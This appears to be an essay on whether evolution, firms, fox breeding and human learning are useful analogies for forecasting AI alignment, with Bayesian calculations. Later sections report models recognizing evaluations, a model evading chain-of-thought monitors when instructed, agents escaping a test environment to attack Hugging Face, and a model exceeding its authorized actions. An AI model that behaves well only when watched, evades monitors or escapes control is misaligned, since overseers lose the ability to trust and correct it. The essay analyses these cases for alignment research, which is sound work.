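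*Alignment is social*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Societies have had some success with this, so institutions have produced good outcomes as well as gamed targets. But the good outcomes depend on things AI systems may lack. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues warn that social norms and institutional structures do not yet constrain AI. Before treating honest employees as a reason for optimism about AI, a forecaster should ask how honest they would be without colleagues, courts or a reputation to lose.

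Competition between firms is closer to evolution, because it determines which firms survive and which practices others copy. Its outcome also looks different from the human one, since markets select for profit and many firms deliberately pursue it. If a firm can have a learned goal at all, this one roughly matches the criterion. This is likely because managers understand profit, which supports the critics' point about having a concept of the criterion. The support is weak, though, because firms consist of evolved people who can work out for themselves what keeps a firm alive. A close match can also be harmful, as when a firm profits while polluting a river that others live beside.

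Selection can also favor behavior that doesn't maximize an individual's chance of reward. Brennan and colleagues imagine many copies of an agent that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards the task, and in the rest it rewards conduct. All the copies face the same state, and any copy that chose wrongly leaves no descendants. If a share $p$ of the copies choose the task and each successful copy leaves $m$ new ones, the long-run growth rate is

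$$0.8\ln(mp)+0.2\ln\big(m(1-p)\big),$$

which is highest when $p=0.8$. A copy that always chose the task would succeed 80 percent of the time, and one that follows the mixture succeeds only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68$ percent of the time. Yet a population in which every copy always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

The result depends on shared risk and all-or-nothing outcomes. Thousands of copies of one AI model probably fit those assumptions better than a market of separate firms does. The result also shows that a forecaster has to say whether the criterion is success on one occasion or survival over many, because the same behavior can fail one criterion and meet the other.

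The model also applies to bonuses. If an agent gives fixed weights to the task and the rule, and the task's weight is above zero, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule even where humans never reward breaking it. An agent that learns from experience can avoid this, but later experience can undo what it learned. Suppose an agent has seen people reward conduct 90 times and the task 10 times, and chooses each in proportion. After 80 more rounds that reward only the task, it chooses the task half the time. With ten times as much early experience, this would take 800 rounds. Violations become more common well before the halfway point. Brennan and colleagues also find that an agent with limited memory is easier to corrupt. They tested these ideas on small neural networks and do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

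### Selective breeding

Breeders decide which traits count, control the conditions in which they test their animals, and look at the results before choosing the next parents. AI developers do much the same when they choose training text, write rewards and test models. People who prefer this comparison argue that it makes more sense to judge dogs by whether they are good company, which is what people bred them for, than by whether they maximize their genetic fitness. By that standard dogs turned out fairly well, and the breeds that attack people unprovoked are mostly those bred for aggression.

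In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in Siberia. He started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. His team tested the pups by offering them food while trying to stroke and handle them. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Typically, no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females were bred. By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the team added a new top class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. That class made up 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent of the population after 40 years.

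Critics dispute how much of this the experiment achieved. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord et al., 2020) traces the founding animals to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. The experiment therefore didn't start with wild animals. Spotted coats also already existed on the Canadian farms, although writers often cite their appearance in some of the experiment's foxes as an unplanned by-product of breeding for tameness.

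This weakens the foxes as an example of selection producing strange side effects. It does much less to weaken the main result, that strict selection on a chosen behavior made that behavior far more common. If the outcome is whether breeders can get the behavior they score, the foxes count as a success. But that success is comparable to low loss in a trained network, and it doesn't settle what a fox wants. One fox may approach because it likes people, another because it expects food and a third because it isn't afraid. All three would pass the breeders' test, just as an agent in a maze with only red doors would earn reward whether it sought doors or red things.

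Breeding also has a limit that gradient descent largely avoids. A breeder can select only among animals that exist. The standard formula for one generation of selection is

$$R=h^2S,$$

where $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, $h^2$ is the share of the variation that offspring inherit in a simple additive way, and $R$ is the resulting change in the average. If the parents score 10 points above average and $h^2$ is 0.3, the next generation gains 3 points. If every animal scores the same, $S$ is zero and nothing happens until a mutation or a new combination of genes supplies a difference. Gradient descent doesn't have to wait, because it calculates which way to move every weight.

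The difference matters most for complicated goals. A breeder could not produce a dog that values human welfare in general, because no dog has that concept and selection would have no variation to work on. Evolution could not instill a desire for genetic fitness for the same reason. Language models don't have this problem because they already have such concepts.

Breeding therefore resembles training in that people choose the criterion, but the two processes change their products differently. The comparison makes training look more promising than wild evolution, as long as the breeder's tests cover the conditions that matter. Breeders never tested how dogs would behave with more power than their owners. A superintelligent dog might be devoted to people and still prefer to replace us with owners who were always with it.

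### Learning within a lifetime

Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, think that the learning a person does during life is a better guide to AI training than evolution is. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that this learning resembles AI training because it adjusts the brain directly, whereas evolution shapes the brain only through a small genome. Human learning is also easier to study, because researchers can observe it and experiment on it, while the pressures on our ancestors are largely guesswork.

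Pope adds that human evolution happened once, but there are billions of people, each with slightly different circuits and experiences. This number helps answer questions about upbringing, such as whether children who grow up with dogs become fond of them, but it helps much less in predicting AI. People share nearly all of their inborn design, so a forecaster can't treat them as independent cases when predicting how learners with a different design will turn out. If people's outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 for that purpose, eight billion people provide no more information than five independent cases. Pope accepts that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, but replies that evolution's single result covers even less of it.

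His strongest argument is that once we know someone's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings, their evolutionary history can't improve a prediction of what they will value. This is correct for predicting that person. But some process also has to set up an AI's reward, and the person's evolutionary history becomes relevant again if we ask how well such a process gets what it selects for.

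Human learning is not a clear success either. Its criterion is the activation of reward circuits, which people mostly don't pursue as a goal in itself. Pope imagines a button that would maximally stimulate your reward circuits but kill someone you love. Most people would refuse to press it. By definition, this refusal is a failure of inner alignment, and Pope says that humans are misaligned with their own reward.

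Turner is optimistic because the mismatch follows a recognizable pattern. People tend to value the kinds of things they found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them, even if that person becomes very powerful. Turner suggests this happens because reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. For example, a child can come to value lollipops or people because children think about them early on.

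This kind of miss may be better for a developer than a match. Developers use reward to teach a system something else, such as honesty, so a system that came to value honesty instead of reward would be a great success. The human case therefore counts as bad if a forecaster records whether the goal matches the criterion, and as fairly good if they record whether it resembles what the criterion rewarded.

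People disagree about how far this extends to more powerful minds. People are kind to each other partly because they have similar amounts of power, and an AI's power might not be similar to theirs. Supporters of the comparison reply that parents love helpless children and that some people care deeply about animals. They add that picking the kindest person in a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection, one for each halving of the candidates, so whatever makes people kind may have plenty of room for improvement. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight led to aircraft that can. These arguments are a good reason to study how kindness develops but a weak reason to expect it in AI, because human children learn with inborn social drives that developers don't know how to copy. Testing people for kindness would also fail to identify those who are kind only while others can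 hold them to account.

Byrnes draws a gloomier conclusion from the same comparison. He imagines a designer named Ev who builds humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of sensible drives. They learn to avoid injury because it hurts, and a sweetness detector on the tongue rewards them for eating sugar when hungry. She tests the design on the savannah, fixes some problems and then leaves it to run without her.

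If Ev came back today, she would find people who worry about walking under ladders and the position of Jupiter, and people who stay indoors exploring imaginary worlds in video games because she had given them a drive to explore. Some would be taking Ozempic because they disliked the hunger she gave them. In the comparison, Ev stands for AI programmers, a human lifetime for training, and adults for trained AIs. Byrnes concludes that even programmers who design an AI's drives carefully should expect its eventual goals to surprise them, particularly if it can invent new technology.

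The example is convincing that Ev would be surprised by the outcome, but a surprising outcome need not be a disaster. She might be baffled by astrology and still be delighted that there are eight billion people. Much of the result also depends on her absence. Evolution never steps in when somebody learns the wrong thing, as Pope notes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), and neither does Ev once she has left. Developers, by contrast, can revise a reward every week. Byrnes replies that there will probably be AIs that act for long periods without human approval, and the comparison is closer for those.

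Pope and Byrnes hardly disagree about how people learn, but they look at different outcomes. Pope has billions of cases because he asks whether an adult's values resemble the experiences that person found rewarding, while Byrnes has only one because he asks whether a civilization still does what its designer wanted.

### Picking a partner

With evolution and AI training, the new candidates make five types, about the number at which Gelman expects the simplest estimates of spread to start working. They add much less in practice, because institutions and human learning both depend on evolved brains, and breeding works on evolved animals. More importantly, no single outcome has been recorded for all five types. The learned goal did not match the criterion in Soares's record for evolution, or in the record for human learning. It roughly matches in profit-seeking firms and is unclear for the foxes,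 while incentive schemes have no entry because they don't create the goals. Two mismatches and one rough match are too few to estimate how much optimizers vary.

A longer list also gives each side more choice. Suppose that four comparison types are each equally likely to have turned out well or badly, independently of the others. The chance that the list contains at least one good outcome and at least one bad one is

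$$1-2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4=0.875,$$

so optimists and pessimists will usually both find a partner they like.

An example that someone picked for its outcome is weaker evidence. Take a forecaster who is certain that all four types share training's rate, and who starts with a uniform prior. One bad case, chosen before anyone knew the result, would raise their forecast for training from 0.50 to 0.67. If an advocate searches all four and reports only that at least one turned out badly, the forecast becomes

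$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-\int_0^1\theta(1-\theta)^4\,d\theta}{1-\int_0^1(1-\theta)^4\,d\theta}=\frac{7}{12}\approx 0.58.$$

The search has halved the increase. If the advocate then reveals all four outcomes and two were good, the forecast returns to 0.50.

In 2022 Pope gave about 60 percent of his weight to human learning, 4 percent to evolution and 36 percent to other evidence, such as economics, politics and results from machine learning. Suppose we average forecasts using these weights, and that we would forecast a 0.9 chance of a bad outcome from evolution alone and 0.3 from the other evidence. The average is 0.20 if our forecast from human learning is 0.1, and 0.62 if it is 0.8. Byrnes could therefore accept all of Pope's weights and forecast about three times the risk. Even if they agree to give evolution little weight, they can still disagree about how to record the human case.

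Pope later added that he had come to rely much more on results from machine learning. He also plays down his favored comparison, human learning, saying it is better than evolution only because evolution is such a poor one. Both remarks fit the earlier calculations, in which direct cases of training soon outweigh any analogy.

The extra types are more useful for finding out which differences matter. Fur farmers and Belyaev's team both bred foxes, with the same genetic mechanisms, but they selected for different traits and got different animals. Comparing their foxes isolates the effect of the choice of criterion much better than comparing foxes with neural networks could. Researchers could study other features the same way, by comparing firms that audit their staff with firms that don't, or children who grew up under close supervision with children who didn't. They would have to name the feature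 and the outcome before looking at the results. Even then, they would be measuring the effect of supervision on foxes, employees or children, and would still have to test its effect on AI systems.

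## Are today's AI systems exchangeable with later ones?

Critics who reject evolution as a guide usually want to use evidence from neural networks instead. Pope writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that predictions should "mostly rely on the current evidence available from AI development." That evidence comes from the kind of process being predicted, and in the earlier calculations, twenty training cases left evolution with almost no influence on the prediction. But those calculations treated all training runs as a single type. Anyone who uses today's networks to predict much more capable ones is judging the two exchangeable, or alike in some weaker way, and that judgement needs support just as the comparison with evolution did.

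Suppose a company has released ten models, each more capable than the last, and two of them turned out badly. With a uniform prior, exchangeability gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance that the next model will too. The figure is the same whether the bad models were the first two or the last two, although most people would worry much more in the second case. Schwarz raised the same problem with his alternating coin. The order of AI models matters because later models are usually more capable.

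We know which models are more capable, so a forecast should use that information. The usual way to do this is regression, which Fortini and Petrone treat as a case of partial exchangeability. Models of equal capability count as exchangeable, and the rate being forecast varies with capability. Regression works best when there are cases both above and below the capability level in question. All existing models are below the level of a more capable future one, so the forecaster has to extrapolate.

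OpenAI's developers, whom Pope quotes, reliably predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, because performance improves regularly with computing power. Nobody has found an equally regular relationship between capability and alignment. Pope relies instead on the fact that alignment methods have kept working through past advances, and adds that the people behind those advances weren't trying to preserve the methods. This is a good reason for optimism about the next few models, but a weaker one for models that differ from today's far more than today's differ from their predecessors.

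Later models learn from what people write about earlier ones, which is a separate reason to doubt exchangeability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that discussion of misaligned AIs in a language model's initial training data can make the finished model less aligned. If so, a failure that people write about at length could make the next failure more likely. Pope is also unsure about the long-term effects of training each generation of models on the previous one's outputs.

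### Before and after

Defenders of the comparison with evolution deny that present and later systems are exchangeable. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist alignment. Developers can test their alignment methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it.

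Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weak AI to predict how a powerful one would behave with making a co-worker named Bob mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse power as dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so his good behavior is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to convince a weak AI that it has a chance to take over. But an AI that is fooled by this is different from one that isn't, and being told about a weapon is different from having built one. Any lesson from the weak AI therefore depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares call "an untested theory of how minds change."

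They wouldn't accept a long record of success either. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions in many fields, yet it fails for a spacecraft near the speed of light, and small anomalies, such as a slight error in Mercury's orbit, were the only earlier signs of this. The example is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it can't show how often extrapolations fail, because they chose it for its failure. The dispute is over whether more capable minds differ from today's as much as fast spacecraft differ from slow ones.

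On this view, only human evolution shows a system crossing into general intelligence. Soares calls it "the one real example." Defenders of the evolution analogy therefore discount present networks because they differ from later ones, much as critics reject evolution because it differs from training. Mowshowitz objects in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard rules out too much. The same objection applies here, since anyone who applied that standard strictly to AI would have to discard much of the evidence from current models.

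### The empty cell

The following table classifies systems by whether they evolved or were trained, and by whether they come before or after the threshold of general intelligence. Its rates of misaligned goals are invented. A goal counts as misaligned here if it leads to behavior that scores badly on the selection criterion.

| | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved | Other animals: 0.2 | Modern humans: 0.8 |
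| Trained | Today's networks: 0.1 | Empty or disputed |

One way to fill the last cell is to assume that crossing the threshold multiplies the odds of a misaligned goal by the same amount in both types. For evolved systems, the odds rise from 0.2/0.8, which is 1/4, to 0.8/0.2, which is 4. That is a factor of 16. For trained systems, the odds start at 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so they become

$$16\times\frac{1}{9}=\frac{16}{9},\qquad\text{which is a probability of}\qquad \frac{16}{16+9}=0.64.$$

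A forecaster who ignores evolution and keeps the rate from today's networks would predict 0.10. This assumes that the threshold makes no difference to trained systems, so it may not be the more cautious choice, even though it uses only direct evidence. Ignoring evolution only removes one reason to expect a difference. A forecaster who did that without assuming there is no difference would have no figure for the last cell.

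Other assumptions give other figures.

| Assumption | Predicted rate for trained systems after the threshold |
|---|---|
| The threshold makes no difference to trained systems | 0.10 |
| Crossing it multiplies the rate by 4 in both types | 0.40 |
| Crossing it multiplies the odds by 16 in both types | 0.64 |
| Crossing it adds 0.6 to the rate in both types | 0.70 |
| After the threshold, both types have the same rate | 0.80 |

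The three middle rows are all based on the assumption that the threshold has "the same effect" on both types, but they differ because there are several ways to measure an effect. Odds are convenient because multiplying them never produces an impossible probability, whereas multiplying a rate of 0.3 by 4 gives 1.2, but that convenience isn't evidence that minds work this way.

The human rate of 0.8 is also much less certain than it looks in the table, because it rests on one species. Suppose a forecaster trusts the other two rates and thinks the threshold is equally likely to multiply the odds by 16 or by 1, with the same multiplier for both types. Before looking at humans, they would predict 0.37 for the empty cell, halfway between 0.10 and 0.64. If humans count as a bad outcome, that outcome was four times as likely under a factor of 16 as under a factor of 1, so the probability of the factor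 of 16 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the prediction rises to 0.53. If humans count as a success, as Cannell argues, the prediction falls to 0.21.

In Soares's own account, apes never ate for the sake of genetic fitness either, so the top row could be filled in differently. If we record goals rather than behavior, apes missed the criterion as badly as humans do, and the evolved rate is close to 1 on both sides of the threshold. Crossing the threshold then changed what these already wrong goals led to. Evolution would give no reason to expect later networks to have worse goals than current ones. The worry would be that current networks already have bad goals at a rate far above 0.1, which developers could miss because they mostly observe behavior.

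### Would better alignment now help later?

If the odds multiply by a fixed amount between today's networks and later ones, current alignment work is valuable even to a pessimist, because cutting the rate among today's networks from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the predicted rate among later ones from 0.64 to 0.14.

Rob Bensinger, who works with Soares at MIRI, says in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present work is "insufficient, not irrelevant." He thinks most current fixes are shallow patches. For example, developers carefully get a model to behave well, and then it misbehaves as soon as users switch to Portuguese. If a patch lowered the observed rate to 0.01 but left the goals alone, the prediction would stay at 0.64, and the odds would jump by a factor of 176 at the threshold, rather than 16. So the assumption of a fixed factor, which makes present work look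 valuable, holds only if that work changes goals as well as behavior.

Bensinger was answering the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects developers to cross the gap in steps. In MacAskill's view, people will align a system slightly weaker than a general intelligence, then work with that system to align the next one, and so on. In the invented example, a factor of 16 could consist of four steps that each double the odds. If the work at each step reduces the doubled odds by a quarter, each step multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the final prediction is 0.36. If the work halves the doubled odds, the rate stays at 0.1.

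Bensinger replies with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. His army grows gradually, but at some point he can stage a successful coup, and earlier tests don't show what he will do then. The example works for a general who hides his intentions, but it is less convincing for faults that appear while the army is still small, and MacAskill's steps would give developers several chances to find those. Bensinger also doubts that AI systems can do much of the work, because a system too weak to notice that its own goals differ from ours is probably too weak to do it properly. That assumes the two abilities arrive at about the same time, which people could test as models improve.

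MacAskill answered that if present work is merely insufficient, people need a reason to be so confident that all of it, including work done with the help of AI, will fall short. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent in one passage, and says he gave 1 to 10 percent on a podcast.

### Have the systems of 2026 crossed the threshold?

Whether the last cell is empty depends on the threshold. Soares describes it as "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous," which humans have and chimpanzees don't. An AI needn't improve itself to reach it, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He imagines a system that masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. There is no public evidence of a 2026 system doing that, so the cell is empty by this standard.

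Byrnes puts the threshold at open-ended learning, in which a system selects good ideas in any field and keeps building on them without people. He found this missing from public models in early 2025. By late 2026 it was less clear whether AI still lacked this ability, since it was speeding up research at Anthropic but doing little of it autonomously. Current systems may have moved toward Byrnes's threshold without crossing it.

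Yudkowsky and Soares's dividing line depends partly on whether people can still correct the system. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their test environment, but OpenAI was able to contain them, so people could still correct them.

A much lower threshold is a system's ability to understand the criterion that shaped it, which people have and apes lack. Language models probably crossed it some time ago, so the last cell already contains many cases. They include chatbots that do what their developers wanted and agents that recognized that an attack was out of bounds but still took part. These cases are mixed, but they are numerous enough to outweigh a single species.

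The same threshold has to apply to both rows of the table. If someone cites humans' understanding of fitness to show that evolution is relevant, but excludes language models because they can't yet take over the world, they are holding evolved systems to a low threshold and trained systems to a high one.

### Does alignment hold as capability grows?

Even if no system has crossed the threshold, forecasters can check whether alignment improves or deteriorates as models approach it. Much of the evidence comes from tests, and more capable models may be better at recognizing them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs that a model recognized it was being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one training run.

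That rise could make a model look safer without changing it. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test and otherwise misbehaves at a constant rate $b$. Testers would observe a misbehavior rate of $0.98b$ at the start of the run and $0.794b$ at the end, an apparent improvement of 19 percent. In practice, a model may recognize a test and behave no differently, so the scores weren't necessarily wrong by this much. But the rise does mean that a test can become less informative over time, and that test results from weaker and stronger models aren't exchangeable even if their goals are.

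OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives evidence both for and against treating today's AI systems as exchangeable with later ones. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" in how well this works compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade such monitoring when testers told them to try. OpenAI saw no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

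OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which is direct evidence that a more capable model can behave better. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also calls Astra the most aligned model in the world, but that is a company's description of its own product. The results on evasion come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show its ability to evade them rather than its tendency to do so.

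The two findings are compatible, but the second makes the first harder to rely on. Suppose monitors catch 90 percent of the older model's violations but 60 percent of the newer one's. The number of unnoticed violations would then stay the same only if the newer model committed a quarter as many violations as the older one.

Changes in design could widen the gap between present and later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm about looped Transformers, networks that run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead the development of an industry-wide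 standard for keeping reasoning readable. Reading a model's reasoning is partly the kind of method that Pope doubts would survive a new architecture, because it works only if the model does enough of its reasoning in text.

Later that September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorized it to do. This counts against the idea that each new model will be better aligned than the last, though it also shows that developers' tests can still catch a serious problem. And because developers don't release models that fail badly enough, someone who studies only released models will underestimate how often training goes wrong.

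Other evidence suggests that alignment can survive at least some changes to a model. *Alignment Pretraining* added examples of AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations to the initial training data. The benefit lasted through two further stages of training, and these models were better aligned than models that got only the later training. However, the later training followed ordinary methods and didn't take the models past any of the proposed thresholds. The same limit applies to the repairs that Chen and colleagues' agents found, which carried over only to somewhat larger models.

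In 2025, a researcher writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argued that existing methods would probably be enough to align early general AI, at least under good conditions. The plan, called Bumpers, allows for a failed first attempt, but it assumes that if an early system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could reveal this in time. So the fall in monitorability is more worrying for this plan than an occasional misaligned model would be.

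Some researchers also have a theoretical reason to expect alignment to keep up. Byrnes summarizes an argument from Pope and Beren Millidge that people find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes anyone making one. An AI that learns human preferences could likewise apply them to things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI stays motivated by those preferences while its own discoveries keep changing its options and its ideas. He compares the change to the way a person's values shift over decades, which a test lasting a few minutes won't reveal. Tests of systems that work and learn for months would be much better evidence on this point than a higher score on ethics questions.

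Soares predicted in 2022 that scores on such tests would improve before the threshold and create a false sense of security, so better scores are only weak evidence against him. If improving scores had a probability of 0.8 under his view and 0.95 under the optimists' view, seeing the improvement would lower the probability of his view from 0.50 to 0.46. Soares admits that people who doubt his view may keep doubting it until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He doesn't name the thresholds but hopes to recognize them when he sees them. Byrnes's open-ended learning is specific enough to serve as one, if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as crossing it and how to check the system's goals afterwards.
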